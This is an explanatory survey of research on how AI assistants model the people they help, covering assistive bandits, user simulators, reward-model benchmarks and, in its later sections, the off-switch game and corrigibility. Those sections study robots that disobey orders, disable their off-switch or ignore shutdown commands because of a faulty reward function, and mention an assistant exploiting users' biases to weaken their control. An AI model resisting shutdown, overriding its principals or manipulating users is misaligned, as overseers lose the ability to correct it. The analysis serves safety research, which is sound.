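To infer the goals, the robot starts by treating soup and salad as equally likely. Bread and spinach settle the question under both models, so only the three tomatoes matter. Under model 1 a tomato says nothing about the goal, and the probability of getting all three goals right is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Under model 2 a tomato means salad with probability 2/3, and the probability is

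$$\frac{1}{3} \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{4}{27} \approx 0.148$$

Model 2 is therefore better for inferring people's goals. Milli and Dragan's proof has an exponent of 3 instead of 2, which would give 8/81 and reverse the result. The 3 is apparently a mistake, since only two of the people who want salad reach for a tomato.

Model 2 does better in this example only because its error happens to cancel an error in the robot's starting belief. Twice as many people want salad as soup, but the robot starts at 50:50. If it started with the right shares, model 1 would also give 4/27.

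Even without that coincidence, a model can predict people's actions much more accurately by capturing details unrelated to the goal, such as how often people pause, while getting the actions that reveal the goal slightly wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues found a related problem in Minecraft, where the model that best predicted single actions didn't train the best assistant. Fitting a model directly for accuracy in inferring goals would avoid this, but Milli and Dragan note that the calculation is much harder.

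### A new case for expecting teachers

In July 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* answered Milli and Dragan, arguing that a pedagogic robot responds more to what the user does, whether or not its human model is accurate, and so gives the user more control over the outcome.

Its block-building task shows how the signals arise. A user who wants the tall shape can start at the side or on top, and a literal robot that initially assigns a 30% probability to the wide shape builds the tall one either way. But suppose the user expects a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes, with a β of 1. After a block at the side, that robot is uncertain which shape the user wants and puts the last block at the side 46% of the time. After a block on top, it is certain the user wants the tall shape and makes the wrong move only 12% of the time. The user can therefore expect 1.08 points from starting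 at the side and 1.76 from starting on top. Users who want the tall shape then start on top, so a block at the side clearly signals the wide shape.

The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if each goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't reduce the reward. The pair then earns as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Checking the conditions and finding the signals takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

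Those conditions exclude many assistance games. Each goal must have at least one action that signals only that goal, so a game with more goals than user actions, like the Minecraft one, can't qualify. In the paperclips game, giving the signal lowers the person's reward by 0.02.

The proof also assumes a perfectly rational user. A real user's choice can be weak evidence of what they want, and how rational they have to be depends on the robot's starting belief. If the robot starts out 30% confident that the user wants the wide shape, a block at the side persuades the pedagogic robot as long as the user's β is at least just over 1. If it starts at 10%, β has to be at least about 10, because a user who wants the tall shape gains only 0.2 points by starting on top and may start at the side anyway.

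The paper checks its results by computation, without human participants, so it can't show how often people would send these signals. Its reward figures do show how the assistant's assumption affects the reward. The table gives the average score for perfectly rational users, who either teach or act literally.

| User | Robot | Score at a 30% starting belief in wide | Score at a 10% starting belief |
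|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Literal | Literal | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Milli and Dragan's ranking still holds, as it must. But the cost of being wrong varies a lot. If the starting belief in the wide shape is b, and b is below one third, the pedagogic robot scores higher on average when the share of users who teach is above

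$$\frac{1 - 3b}{1 - b}$$

At a 30% belief, only 14% of users need to be teaching for the assistant to do better by expecting it, so the assumption is probably worth making. At a 10% belief, 78% need to be teaching, and the 70.0% from the grid experiment would be too few if that figure carried over to blocks.

The argument about control is stronger when we look at each goal separately. With the literal robot and a starting belief below one third, everyone who wants the wide shape scores 0, whether they teach or not. With the pedagogic robot they all score 2, because even a literal user who wants the wide shape starts at the side. Literal users who want the tall shape do worse with the pedagogic robot. Half of them start at the side and get the wrong shape, so their average drops from 2 to 1. If they worked out what had gone wrong, they could get the tall shape next time by starting on top.

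## Assistants paired with people they were not built for

The pedagogic robot failed with literal users because it treated their actions as teaching. Those users knew what they wanted, but many people find out only as they go along. Someone arranging a desk may move the lamp to see whether they like it there, and an assistant that interprets the move as a settled preference learns the wrong preference.

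*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* turns this into a game. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different rates, and nobody knows the rates at the start. Each round has three steps:

1. The user asks for an arm, based on the payouts so far.
2. The assistant pulls that arm or a different one, based on past requests and pulls.
3. The user sees which arm the assistant pulled and what it paid.

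The assistant never sees a payout. Its only evidence about the arms is what the user asks for. If μ* is the best arm's average payout and μ(a_t) is the average payout of the arm pulled in round t, the regret after T rounds is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu^* - \mu(a_t)\big)$$

An assistant is consistent if R(T)/T approaches zero, so that in the long run it pulls the best arm almost every time.

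Helping people who already know which arm is better is easy, even if they often ask for the wrong one. The assistant can pull whichever arm they have requested most often. If such a person asks for the better of two arms 70% of the time, and its average payout is 0.2 higher, the expected regret never exceeds 2.4, however long the game lasts. No one who has to learn which arm is better from the payouts can guarantee such a limit, because for some payout rates their regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

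Choosing the arm the user requests most often also works for some people who are still learning. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* proves that this strategy is consistent if the user requests the best arm more often than any other. Skalse and Abate give nearly the same condition for inferring the right optimal policy with a Boltzmann model.

### How an assistant can lock in a bad choice

A greedy learner, who always asks for the arm that has looked best so far, can break that condition. Suppose a diner's usual lunch pleases them on 40% of days, while a new dish would please them on 80%. The diner knows the first figure but considers every success rate for the new dish equally likely. Those rates average 50%, so the diner asks for the new dish. There is a 20% chance that the first serving disappoints. If it does, the diner's estimate for the new dish falls to one third, and the next day they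 ask for the usual lunch.

Each dish now has one request. If the assistant breaks ties in favour of the latest request, it serves the usual lunch. The diner learns nothing new from this, so they ask for the usual lunch again, and the assistant serves it every day from then on. The loss is 0.4 a day.

The diner would have made the same mistake alone, so the wrong human model does no direct harm here, but it prevents the assistant from correcting the mistake. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* also proves that an assistant can be consistent when paired with anyone who most often requests the arm with the best average record. The assistant has to pull every arm from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise pull the most requested one. In the example, it would occasionally serve the new dish until the dish's record was clearly better. An assistant built on the assumption that the diner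 already knows what they like has no reason to do that.

A similar difference appeared in simulations where the assistant moved first and could either pull an arm or let the user choose. When trained with a learner, it first tried the arms on the user's behalf, then watched what the user chose, and finally kept to the arm it thought best. When trained with a user who already knew the arms, it skipped the first step.

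### A poor player who is easy to help

Users who do badly alone can be the easiest to help. A user who follows the "win-stay, lose-shift" rule asks for the same arm again if it just paid, and otherwise asks for a different arm at random. With two arms that pay 80% and 40% of the time, this user spends a quarter of all rounds on the worse arm and never improves.

But each request reveals the last payout, because the user asks for the same arm again if it paid and a different one if it didn't. An assistant that knows this rule can recover every payout and then use the best strategy for an ordinary bandit. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the assisted user had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player.

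In general, an assistant can only do as well as the requests are informative. If it pulls the wrong one of N arms with probability at most f, the requests must contain at least

$$(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits. Across twelve simulated kinds of user, the more the first five requests revealed about the best arm, the lower the assisted regret, with a correlation of −0.82. People who chose more predictably tended to be easier to help.

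### When help is worse than none

Win-stay, lose-shift works as a code only if the assistant has the right codebook. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* reports what happened when six assistants, each trained with one kind of simulated user, were paired with all six kinds:

- Greedy users request the arm with the best record, except for a random request 10% of the time.
- Win-stay users follow the rule above.
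- Thompson users request each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the payouts so far.
- Optimistic users favour arms that may still turn out to be good, with some randomness. Researchers have used this rule to model people.
- Gittins users follow a strategy that is close to optimal for someone who discounts later rewards.
- Informed users know the best arm from the start and request it, except for a random request 10% of the time.

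The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with no assistance.

| Actual user | Assumed greedy | Assumed win-stay | Assumed Thompson | Assumed optimistic | Assumed Gittins | Assumed informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
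| Optimistic | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

In 16 of the 30 mismatched pairings, the user would have been better off with no help. An assistant that always pulled the requested arm would score zero in every row, so these assistants did harm by overruling requests they had misinterpreted.

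The informed user, who has settled values and makes random mistakes, is the closest to the Bradley–Terry model of a person. An assistant that assumed this kind of user made four of the five kinds of learner worse off and caused the largest loss in the table. In a separate test, for three of the five learners, the same assumption made the assistant's estimates of the payouts worse after five requests than they were at the start. One of the three was the optimistic user, who still gained from this assistant, so bad inference doesn't always lead to bad help.

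Some wrong models were fairly safe. The assistant trained with greedy users helped everyone except the Gittins user and averaged a gain of 0.72 over the six rows, while the one trained with Gittins users averaged a loss of 1.15. Assuming that people learn well is therefore not the safest choice.

The Gittins user lost 0.71 even with an assistant trained for them. The paper attributes this to the approximate training method, which may also explain some of the other small losses. Every user in these tests was a short program following one strategy, but real people probably mix strategies or switch between them.

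### Training a chatbot against a simulated user

Training a chatbot over whole conversations takes more users than anyone can recruit, so engineers usually have a second language model, called a user simulator, play the user. The chatbot learns to help whoever the simulator imitates. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulator matters to real people.

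They trained copies of one small, 3-billion-parameter assistant and varied only the user simulator. The set-up resembles an assistance game because the simulator receives a summary of what the user wants, taken from a real conversation, while the assistant sees only the messages. After at most five exchanges, two language models, both given the user's goal, score the conversation, and the assistant learns to raise that score.

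One simulator was an ordinary chatbot instructed to play a user who is vague, makes little effort and sometimes gets things wrong. For the other, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the users' side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with two unnamed assistants for at least five turns, picking the better reply each time and continuing from it. "Original" in the table means the assistant before this training.

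| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned, against trained with role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator looked very successful in simulation but made no detectable difference to people. The next table gives the language models' scores, out of 100, when Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with different simulated users.

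| Simulated user in the test | Original | Trained with role-playing | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

An engineer who tested only with the role-playing user would see a gain of 20 points and no real difference between the two trained assistants. The difference appears with the second fine-tuned simulator, which learned from other conversations with other chatbots and was not used to train either assistant.

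Role-playing models simulate cooperative, orderly users who almost never end a conversation themselves. Real users leave things out, rephrase them confusingly and lose patience. An assistant trained only with role-playing models gets into situations it hasn't seen before, and its mistakes can build up. When Suh and colleagues tested an assistant trained with a role-playing user on the fine-tuned simulated user, it fell further behind with each turn.

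Even the fine-tuned simulator overestimated the benefit of training. The assistant trained with role-playing scored 12 points higher than the original in simulation, but people saw no improvement. The gap is a reason not to rely on simulated tests alone, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because people were given only writing tasks.

### Whether a bigger simulator helps

Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. Language models check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation. The table shows the share of requirements each assistant met, listed by the simulator used to train it.

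| Simulator used in training | Simulator size (parameters) | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing | 14 billion | 53.6% |
| Role-playing, with a real first message | 14 billion | 56.6% |
| The same, with varied personas | 14 billion | 57.7% |
| The same, with a newer and larger model | 32 billion | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 7 billion | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 14 billion | 61.5% |
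| Fine-tuned | 32 billion | 64.8% |

Making the role-playing user more realistic helped, but using a larger model to play the user had no statistically significant effect. Among fine-tuned simulators, the largest model did significantly better than the smaller ones. A plausible reason is that a stronger chatbot writes more fluently without becoming more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users more accurately.

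Realism is hard to measure directly, as Laidlaw and colleagues found when the model that best predicted Minecraft players' behaviour didn't train the best assistant. Here, how closely a simulator matched people's typical word length or capitalisation was a poor guide to the quality of the assistant it trained. How well it predicted when people would end a conversation was a better guide.

The human study probably shows the fine-tuned simulator at its best, because it compared it with the simplest role-playing simulator, in the second row of the table. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with that simplest version 63.9% of the time, and the one trained with personas 58.5% of the time. Writing also favours the fine-tuned simulator. The gap was widest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and was not statistically significant in mathematics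 or coding, where success depends more on getting the right answer than on following the user.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, later found a much smaller difference between role-playing and fine-tuned simulators. Training with a role-playing simulator raised a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant's WildBench score from 28.8% to 39.8%, and training with a fine-tuned one raised it to 40.6%. For an assistant of the same size, Suh and colleagues had reported 37.8% and 42.9%, respectively, when both simulators began from a real first message. The experiments used different simulators, judges and scoring, so it isn't clear how large a difference to expect elsewhere. Naous and colleagues didn't test their assistants with people.

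In the paper's main proposal, the simulator also privately rates the assistant's last reply from the user's point of view before writing each message, and the assistant trains on those ratings instead of a separate judge's. This brought the score to 41.4% and cut the computing needed by more than half. The smallest simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with real people's, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing model's.

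The ratings it learned from, however, were another language model's guesses about what WildChat users had been thinking. In this design, the human model supplies both the user's replies and the reward, so one mistaken assumption about users could distort both. If the simulated user likes long answers more than real users do, it will reward them and also continue the conversation as if satisfied.

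### Training without a simulated user

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator. They took real WildChat conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the assistant write the next reply. The same language models scored the reply, and the exchange ended there, so the training included no user response to it.

This is the nearest available comparison with RLHF, which also usually judges one reply at a time. It tests what an assistant gains or loses by training with a forecast of the user. The reward came from language models instead of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to labelers' choices, so the comparison doesn't test the human model used in Bradley–Terry reward learning.

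| Training | WildBench requirements met | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Score with second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator with personas | 57.7% | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Real conversations, one reply at a time | 61.0% | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Training with a poor forecast was worse than training with none. A good forecast added about two points in simulated conversations but almost nothing on WildBench, where the bottom two assistants in the table were evenly matched when compared directly.

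The two tests favour different assistants. WildBench tests a single reply to a real conversation, which is exactly what the assistant without a simulator was trained to produce. The simulated conversations are closer to what the other assistants were trained on. People never judged the assistant trained without a simulator, though that comparison would be the most useful.

The data may matter more than the method. Both of the stronger assistants learned from real users' messages throughout the conversation, while the role-playing simulator had only the opening messages from real users. But training one reply at a time still discourages clarifying questions. This does little harm if users' first messages usually make their needs clear. It would do more harm in a task like the Minecraft one, where an assistant has to work out the goal over many steps.

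### Inferring the user's biases along with their goals

An assistant doesn't have to fix its human model in advance. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, give it a belief about the user's biases as well as about what the user wants. Writing φ for the biases, the update after the assistant gives advice a′ and the user takes action a^H is

$$b'(\theta, \varphi) \propto \pi_H(a^H \mid s, a'; \theta, \varphi)\, b(\theta, \varphi)$$

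Their assistant mostly advises and leaves the user to act. In the human model, the user first thinks of an action a, then switches to the advised action a′ with probability σ(β[Q(a′) − Q(a)]), where Q is how good the user thinks each action is. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the choice between the advice and the user's own idea.

One of their tasks is planning a day of sightseeing. Some simulated users refuse any sight more than 500 metres from their current route, however much they would enjoy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant starts out 50% sure that the user likes museums and 50% sure that they have this habit. Users without the habit accept a suggested museum 90% of the time if they like museums and 10% of the time if they don't. The assistant suggests a museum across town, and the user says no.

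An assistant that doesn't know about the user's habit of avoiding distant sights lowers its belief that they like museums to 10%, while one that allows for the habit lowers it only to 37%. The user then accepts a suggestion to visit a museum round the corner. The second assistant is now 84% sure that the user likes museums and 85% sure that they avoid distant sights. The first is back at 50%, where it was before the two suggestions.

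In 75 simulated trips, about half the users had the habit. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred whether a user had it did significantly better than one that assumed everybody did and one that assumed nobody did. A second task simulated managers who over- or underestimated demand for their products by an unknown amount. They earned 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. An automatic system that knew the true reward and made every decision itself earned 187.6.

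De Peuter and Kaski credit part of this success to the assistant giving advice instead of acting. A user can ignore a bad suggestion, but a bad action by the assistant takes effect. A system that watched the managers, inferred their goals and biases and then took over earned only 165.6.

Advice isn't always harmless, though, even when every suggestion is correct. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a user who can go left for a certain 0.5 points, or go right and face a second choice. There, right is worth 1 and left is worth −1. Alone, the user goes left and gets 0.5. The assistant suggests the best plan, which is right both times. The user accepts each suggestion with probability α. Otherwise they go left at the first choice and pick at random at the second. The expected score is

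$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha^2$$

Advising the user to leave the safe path has an expected payoff above 0.5 only if α, the probability that the user accepts a suggestion, is more than 0.5. At an α of 0.25, the expected payoff is 0.44, because the assistant sometimes persuades the user to leave the safe path and then fails to persuade them again. If the assistant estimated α at 0.8, it would expect 0.74 and keep giving the same advice. In Dieckow and Murena's simulations, too, the worst results came from greatly overestimating how often the user accepts advice.

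Their assistant estimates α during the interaction, along with what the user does when they reject a suggestion. With users who accepted at most 30% of suggestions, it did as well as an assistant that knew the true values. When each suggestion made users less willing to accept the next and the assistant could stay silent, it made suggestions only when they mattered.

Both methods need someone to list the possible biases in advance. If a user's bias isn't on the list, the assistant's model of that user is still wrong, and De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they didn't test this case. The simulated tourists had a kind of bias the assistant already knew about, and neither study involved real people. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the list, together with the assistant's initial belief about which biases are likely, has to supply the assumption that separates goals from biases.

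De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could use those biases to weaken that person's control.

### Learning from repeated interaction

An assistant could also learn from results without a model of the user. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse, the assistant sees the reward after every round, so it can run a separate learning process for each action the user might take and track which responses have led to high rewards.

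In Fisac and colleagues' example, a user presses a blue or a red button to ask for an object. The assistant needs no prior information about whether the button and object colours match or are swapped. It tries an object after each press, observes the reward, and soon learns the right pairing. If it starts with the wrong assumption, it loses a few rounds.

The user and assistant approach their guaranteed 63% of the best fixed pair's reward over time. Over T rounds, their total gap below that level grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the limit on the average gap per round shrinks like T^(−1/4), and halving that limit takes 16 times as many rounds. If they agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of plan, the limit on the total gap improves to about T^(1/2), and halving the limit on the average gap takes 4 times as many rounds.

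The proof gives the players different duties. The user plans for both, follows their own half of the plan, and rarely changes it. The assistant adapts quickly whenever the user changes the plan. The assistant's part is easy to program, since any learning method that adapts fast enough will do, but real people won't follow the algorithm that the proof assigns to the user.

The user must also know, in every round, what they want. Their preferences may change over time, but not in response to what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits without that restriction. The diner fails the first requirement because they don't yet know whether they like the new dish.

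The biggest assumption is that the assistant sees the reward. In the assistive bandit it never does, and in most real uses it would see only a stand-in, such as a rating or whether the user came back. An assistant that learns from ratings needs a model of how people rate things, so the biases that labelers pass on to a reward model can affect it too. Still, a user who sees the assistant's edit in a shared document and undoes it gives fairly direct evidence about the result, and the assistant can collect a lot of this evidence without modeling how the person thinks.

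### Giving the user more options

An assistant can also skip inferring a reward and try to increase the user's empowerment, as in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. A common way to measure empowerment is the mutual information between the user's action and the state that follows:

$$I(a^H; s' \mid s)$$

Suppose a corridor has four doors to different rooms, and two are stuck. A user who is equally likely to take either working door has 1 bit of influence over where they end up. If the assistant frees the other two doors and the user is equally likely to take any of the four, that influence rises to 2 bits. The assistant can therefore be useful without knowing which room the user wants.

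An assistant that tries to increase its user's influence still has to decide which behaviour to count. If it measures the most influence that any pattern of actions would give, it might spend its time freeing doors to rooms that nobody wants to enter. To measure the influence people have when they act as they really do, it needs a model or a record of their behaviour. An error in that model would probably do less damage than a wrong reward, because the assistant would free a less useful door instead of pushing the user through one.

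Unlike the work on inferring biases and on repeated games, this approach has some evidence from real users. In a 2025 study by Ellis and colleagues, 14 of 18 people (78%) preferred an assistant trained for empowerment to a conventional one. If the two were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time. The result is promising, but the group was small, and people's preference between two assistants is only a rough guide to how much either one helped.

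The diner example shows a limit of empowering people. Both dishes are on the menu every day, so the diner already has as much influence over lunch as an empowering assistant could give them. The diner needs a reason to order the new dish again, and the assistant can offer one only if it suspects that they gave up on the dish too soon.

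## Noticing and correcting a wrong human model

A wrong human model does less damage if someone notices the error early and can undo its effects. Developers look for errors in a reward model before release, mostly by testing it against more labels. With an assistance policy, the user can also object to a mistake while the policy is running, but the policy interprets that objection using the same human model that led to the mistake.

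### Checking a reward model before release

The basic check is to test the reward model on held-out comparisons, which developers kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of these pairs in which it gives the labeler's preferred reply the higher score. This check detects a reward model that has too little data or has memorised its training pairs. It can't detect a bias that also appears in the held-out labels, and a reward model without that bias gets a lower accuracy.

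Suppose a short draft is 0.5 points better than one 200 words longer, but labelers' preference for length adds 0.5 points per hundred words. Labelers then see the longer draft as 0.5 points better and choose it in 62% of comparisons. On held-out pairs like this, a reward model that has learned this preference agrees with 62% of the labels and one with the correct scores agrees with 38%, so a developer who selects the model with higher held-out accuracy will select the biased one.

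Public benchmarks mostly measure the same kind of accuracy on pairs that someone else collected. That helps if the first labelers had unusual biases, but not if most people share the labelers' biases. Pairs with a verifiable answer, like the padded mathematics solutions that Fein and colleagues used, can expose a common bias, but only if somebody thought to test for it.

Developers can also collect comparisons of the policy's new replies and use them to refit the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training. This helps against over-optimization because labelers see the strange outputs the policy has learned to produce and can mark them as worse. But labelers who like long replies will keep preferring padded ones, and retraining will reinforce the padding until replies grow too long even for them.

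### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

A reward model's accuracy on benchmarks is an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy it produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several findings that more accurate reward models don't necessarily lead to stronger language models. One likely reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Scoring a good reply 0.01 points above a bad one counts as much toward accuracy as scoring it 3 points above, but the smaller gap barely changes the policy.

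*RewardBench 2* (2025), a general benchmark, lists eight strong reward models with scores between 55.5 and 68.5. The policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The correlation across the eight is about −0.2, which is negligible with so few models. The paper advises developers to consider both a reward model's benchmark score and how the model relates to the policy it will train.

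Benchmarks closer to the intended use seem to predict the trained policy's performance better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train copies of one 8-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of generative judges' verdicts was a poor predictor of the trained policy's performance. A score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with performance on one dataset. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a reward model follows individual users' preferences, claims a much closer link to policy quality than other benchmarks have.

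Each of those three papers favours its own measure, so their comparisons warrant some caution until other groups repeat them. Even a strong correlation between the benchmark and the trained policy's rating can mislead, because both will be wrong in the same way if the policy's judge likes length as much as the labelers did.

A user who objects to a released policy's answer may get a better one in that conversation, but the reward model doesn't change. The error remains until developers notice a pattern, collect better labels and retrain. However, the same mistake appears in many conversations, which makes the pattern easier to find, and one retraining can correct it for everyone.

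### The off-switch game

An assistance policy can respond to an objection at once, if it believes the objection. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when it would. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, who knows U while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

- It can act immediately, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
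- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action whenever U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is at least the value of the robot's best choice on its own. The robot waits even if it is nearly sure that the action is good, because it loses nothing by letting the human stop it in the remaining cases.

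Human error changes this. Suppose the assistant gives an 80% chance that the action is worth 1 and a 20% chance that it is worth −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.4. If the human allows the action with probability σ(βU), waiting is worth

$$0.8\,\sigma(\beta) - 0.4\,\sigma(-2\beta)$$

| Human's reliability | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.80 | 0.40 | Wait |
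| β = 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Wait |
| β = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | Act |
| β = 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Act |

For an assistant deciding whether to accept oversight, underestimating people's reliability (β) can be worse than overestimating it. If the human's β is 2 and the assistant assumes 0.5, it acts without waiting and loses 0.30. If the human's β is 0.5 and the assistant assumes 2, it waits when it should have acted and loses only 0.01. By contrast, overestimating reliability was the more harmful mistake when inferring rewards.

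Confidence about the goal also matters. If the assistant were certain that the action was worth 1, waiting would be worth σ(β), which is below 1 for anyone who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about U defers only to a perfectly rational human. When the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, its incentive to wait is

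$$\Delta = s^2\,\mathbb{E}[p'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here p(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, p′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the human's choice, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the choice depends on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if someone pressed the switch at random.

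The result doesn't depend on those particular curves. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again finds that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human must be uncertain to leave its switch alone. The paper assumes that both sides know the starting belief, which it acknowledges is unlikely in practice.

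In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Deferring can also be the wrong choice. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In the off-switch game, the robot can get further information only from the human's decision. A robot with another source might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

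### When acting on inferred preferences beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question from one decision to a series of orders. In each round, a person tells a robot which action to take, and the robot may follow the order or choose a different action. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and only the person knows the weights θ.

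If the robot's models are right, choosing the action with the highest expected reward never does worse on average than obeying every order. Unless the person is perfectly rational, it eventually does strictly better, because evidence from many orders lets the robot recognise a mistaken one. The robot improves on obedience only by disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only when the order is optimal. A more erratic person eventually gains more from such a robot, although the robot takes longer to learn their preferences.

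How much a wrong β matters depends on how the robot infers θ. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the θ that makes the orders most probable. As in Bradley–Terry training, a wrong β only rescales its estimate, so the same action still scores highest. The optimal robot also uses a prior belief, which has its own scale. A wrong β changes how heavily it weighs the orders relative to that prior, which can change its action. So the robot that is optimal when the model is correct is more sensitive to this error than the simpler maximum-likelihood robot.

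Missing features are more serious. Suppose a robot values routes only by time and battery use, and can take a short, medium or long route, with longer routes using proportionally more of both. Its owner orders the medium route because it avoids a sleeping dog. No weights on time and battery make the medium route best, because the short route is better if the owner wants to save them and the long one is better otherwise. The robot will therefore never obey the order, however often the owner repeats it.

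In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still reached the best possible result. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation describes the misalignment from missing features as persistent, because the robot still has some chance of acting suboptimally no matter how long the interaction lasts.

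Milli and colleagues detect a wrong model by checking how a maximum-likelihood robot would respond to single orders. After seeing one order, that robot should choose the ordered action unless no θ could make that action best. The robot therefore obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether it would have chosen the same action based on that order alone. If it would often have chosen differently, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it continues to obey. A trial of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the long-run results of the others.

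### Corrections that a faulty assistant can't believe

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's belief about U is correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), considers what happens if a programmer makes a mistake in the reward function. In his example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One system in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

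The faulty system assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54, depending on θ. It treats an order to take the safe action as evidence about θ, but it values the risky action more in either case, so the order can't change its choice. Adding a shutdown instruction worth 0 doesn't help, for the same reason. The disaster happens 5% of the time, when the system is faulty and θ is 1, and lowers the average result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

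The wide-shape builder in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* had a milder form of this problem, since the assistant had the right goal on its list but gave it too low a probability. In Carey's case, the list contains no θ that would make shutting down the right choice, so uncertainty over the list gives the system no reason to defer.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant of this type will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the assistant knows everything the human has observed. The latter would fail if a driver braked after seeing a child behind the car, but the car's camera was too dirty to show the child.

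### The price of a broader prior or a rule to obey

One reply to Carey is to let the system doubt its reward function. Say it gives a probability q to the possibility that the sign is wrong. Suppose people order a shutdown 99.5% of the time when one is needed and 0.5% of the time when it isn't. After a shutdown order, carrying on has a negative expected value if

$$0.995 \times \frac{q}{2} \times (-50) \;+\; 0.005 \times \left[\frac{1}{2} \times 2 + \frac{1-q}{2} \times 54\right] < 0$$

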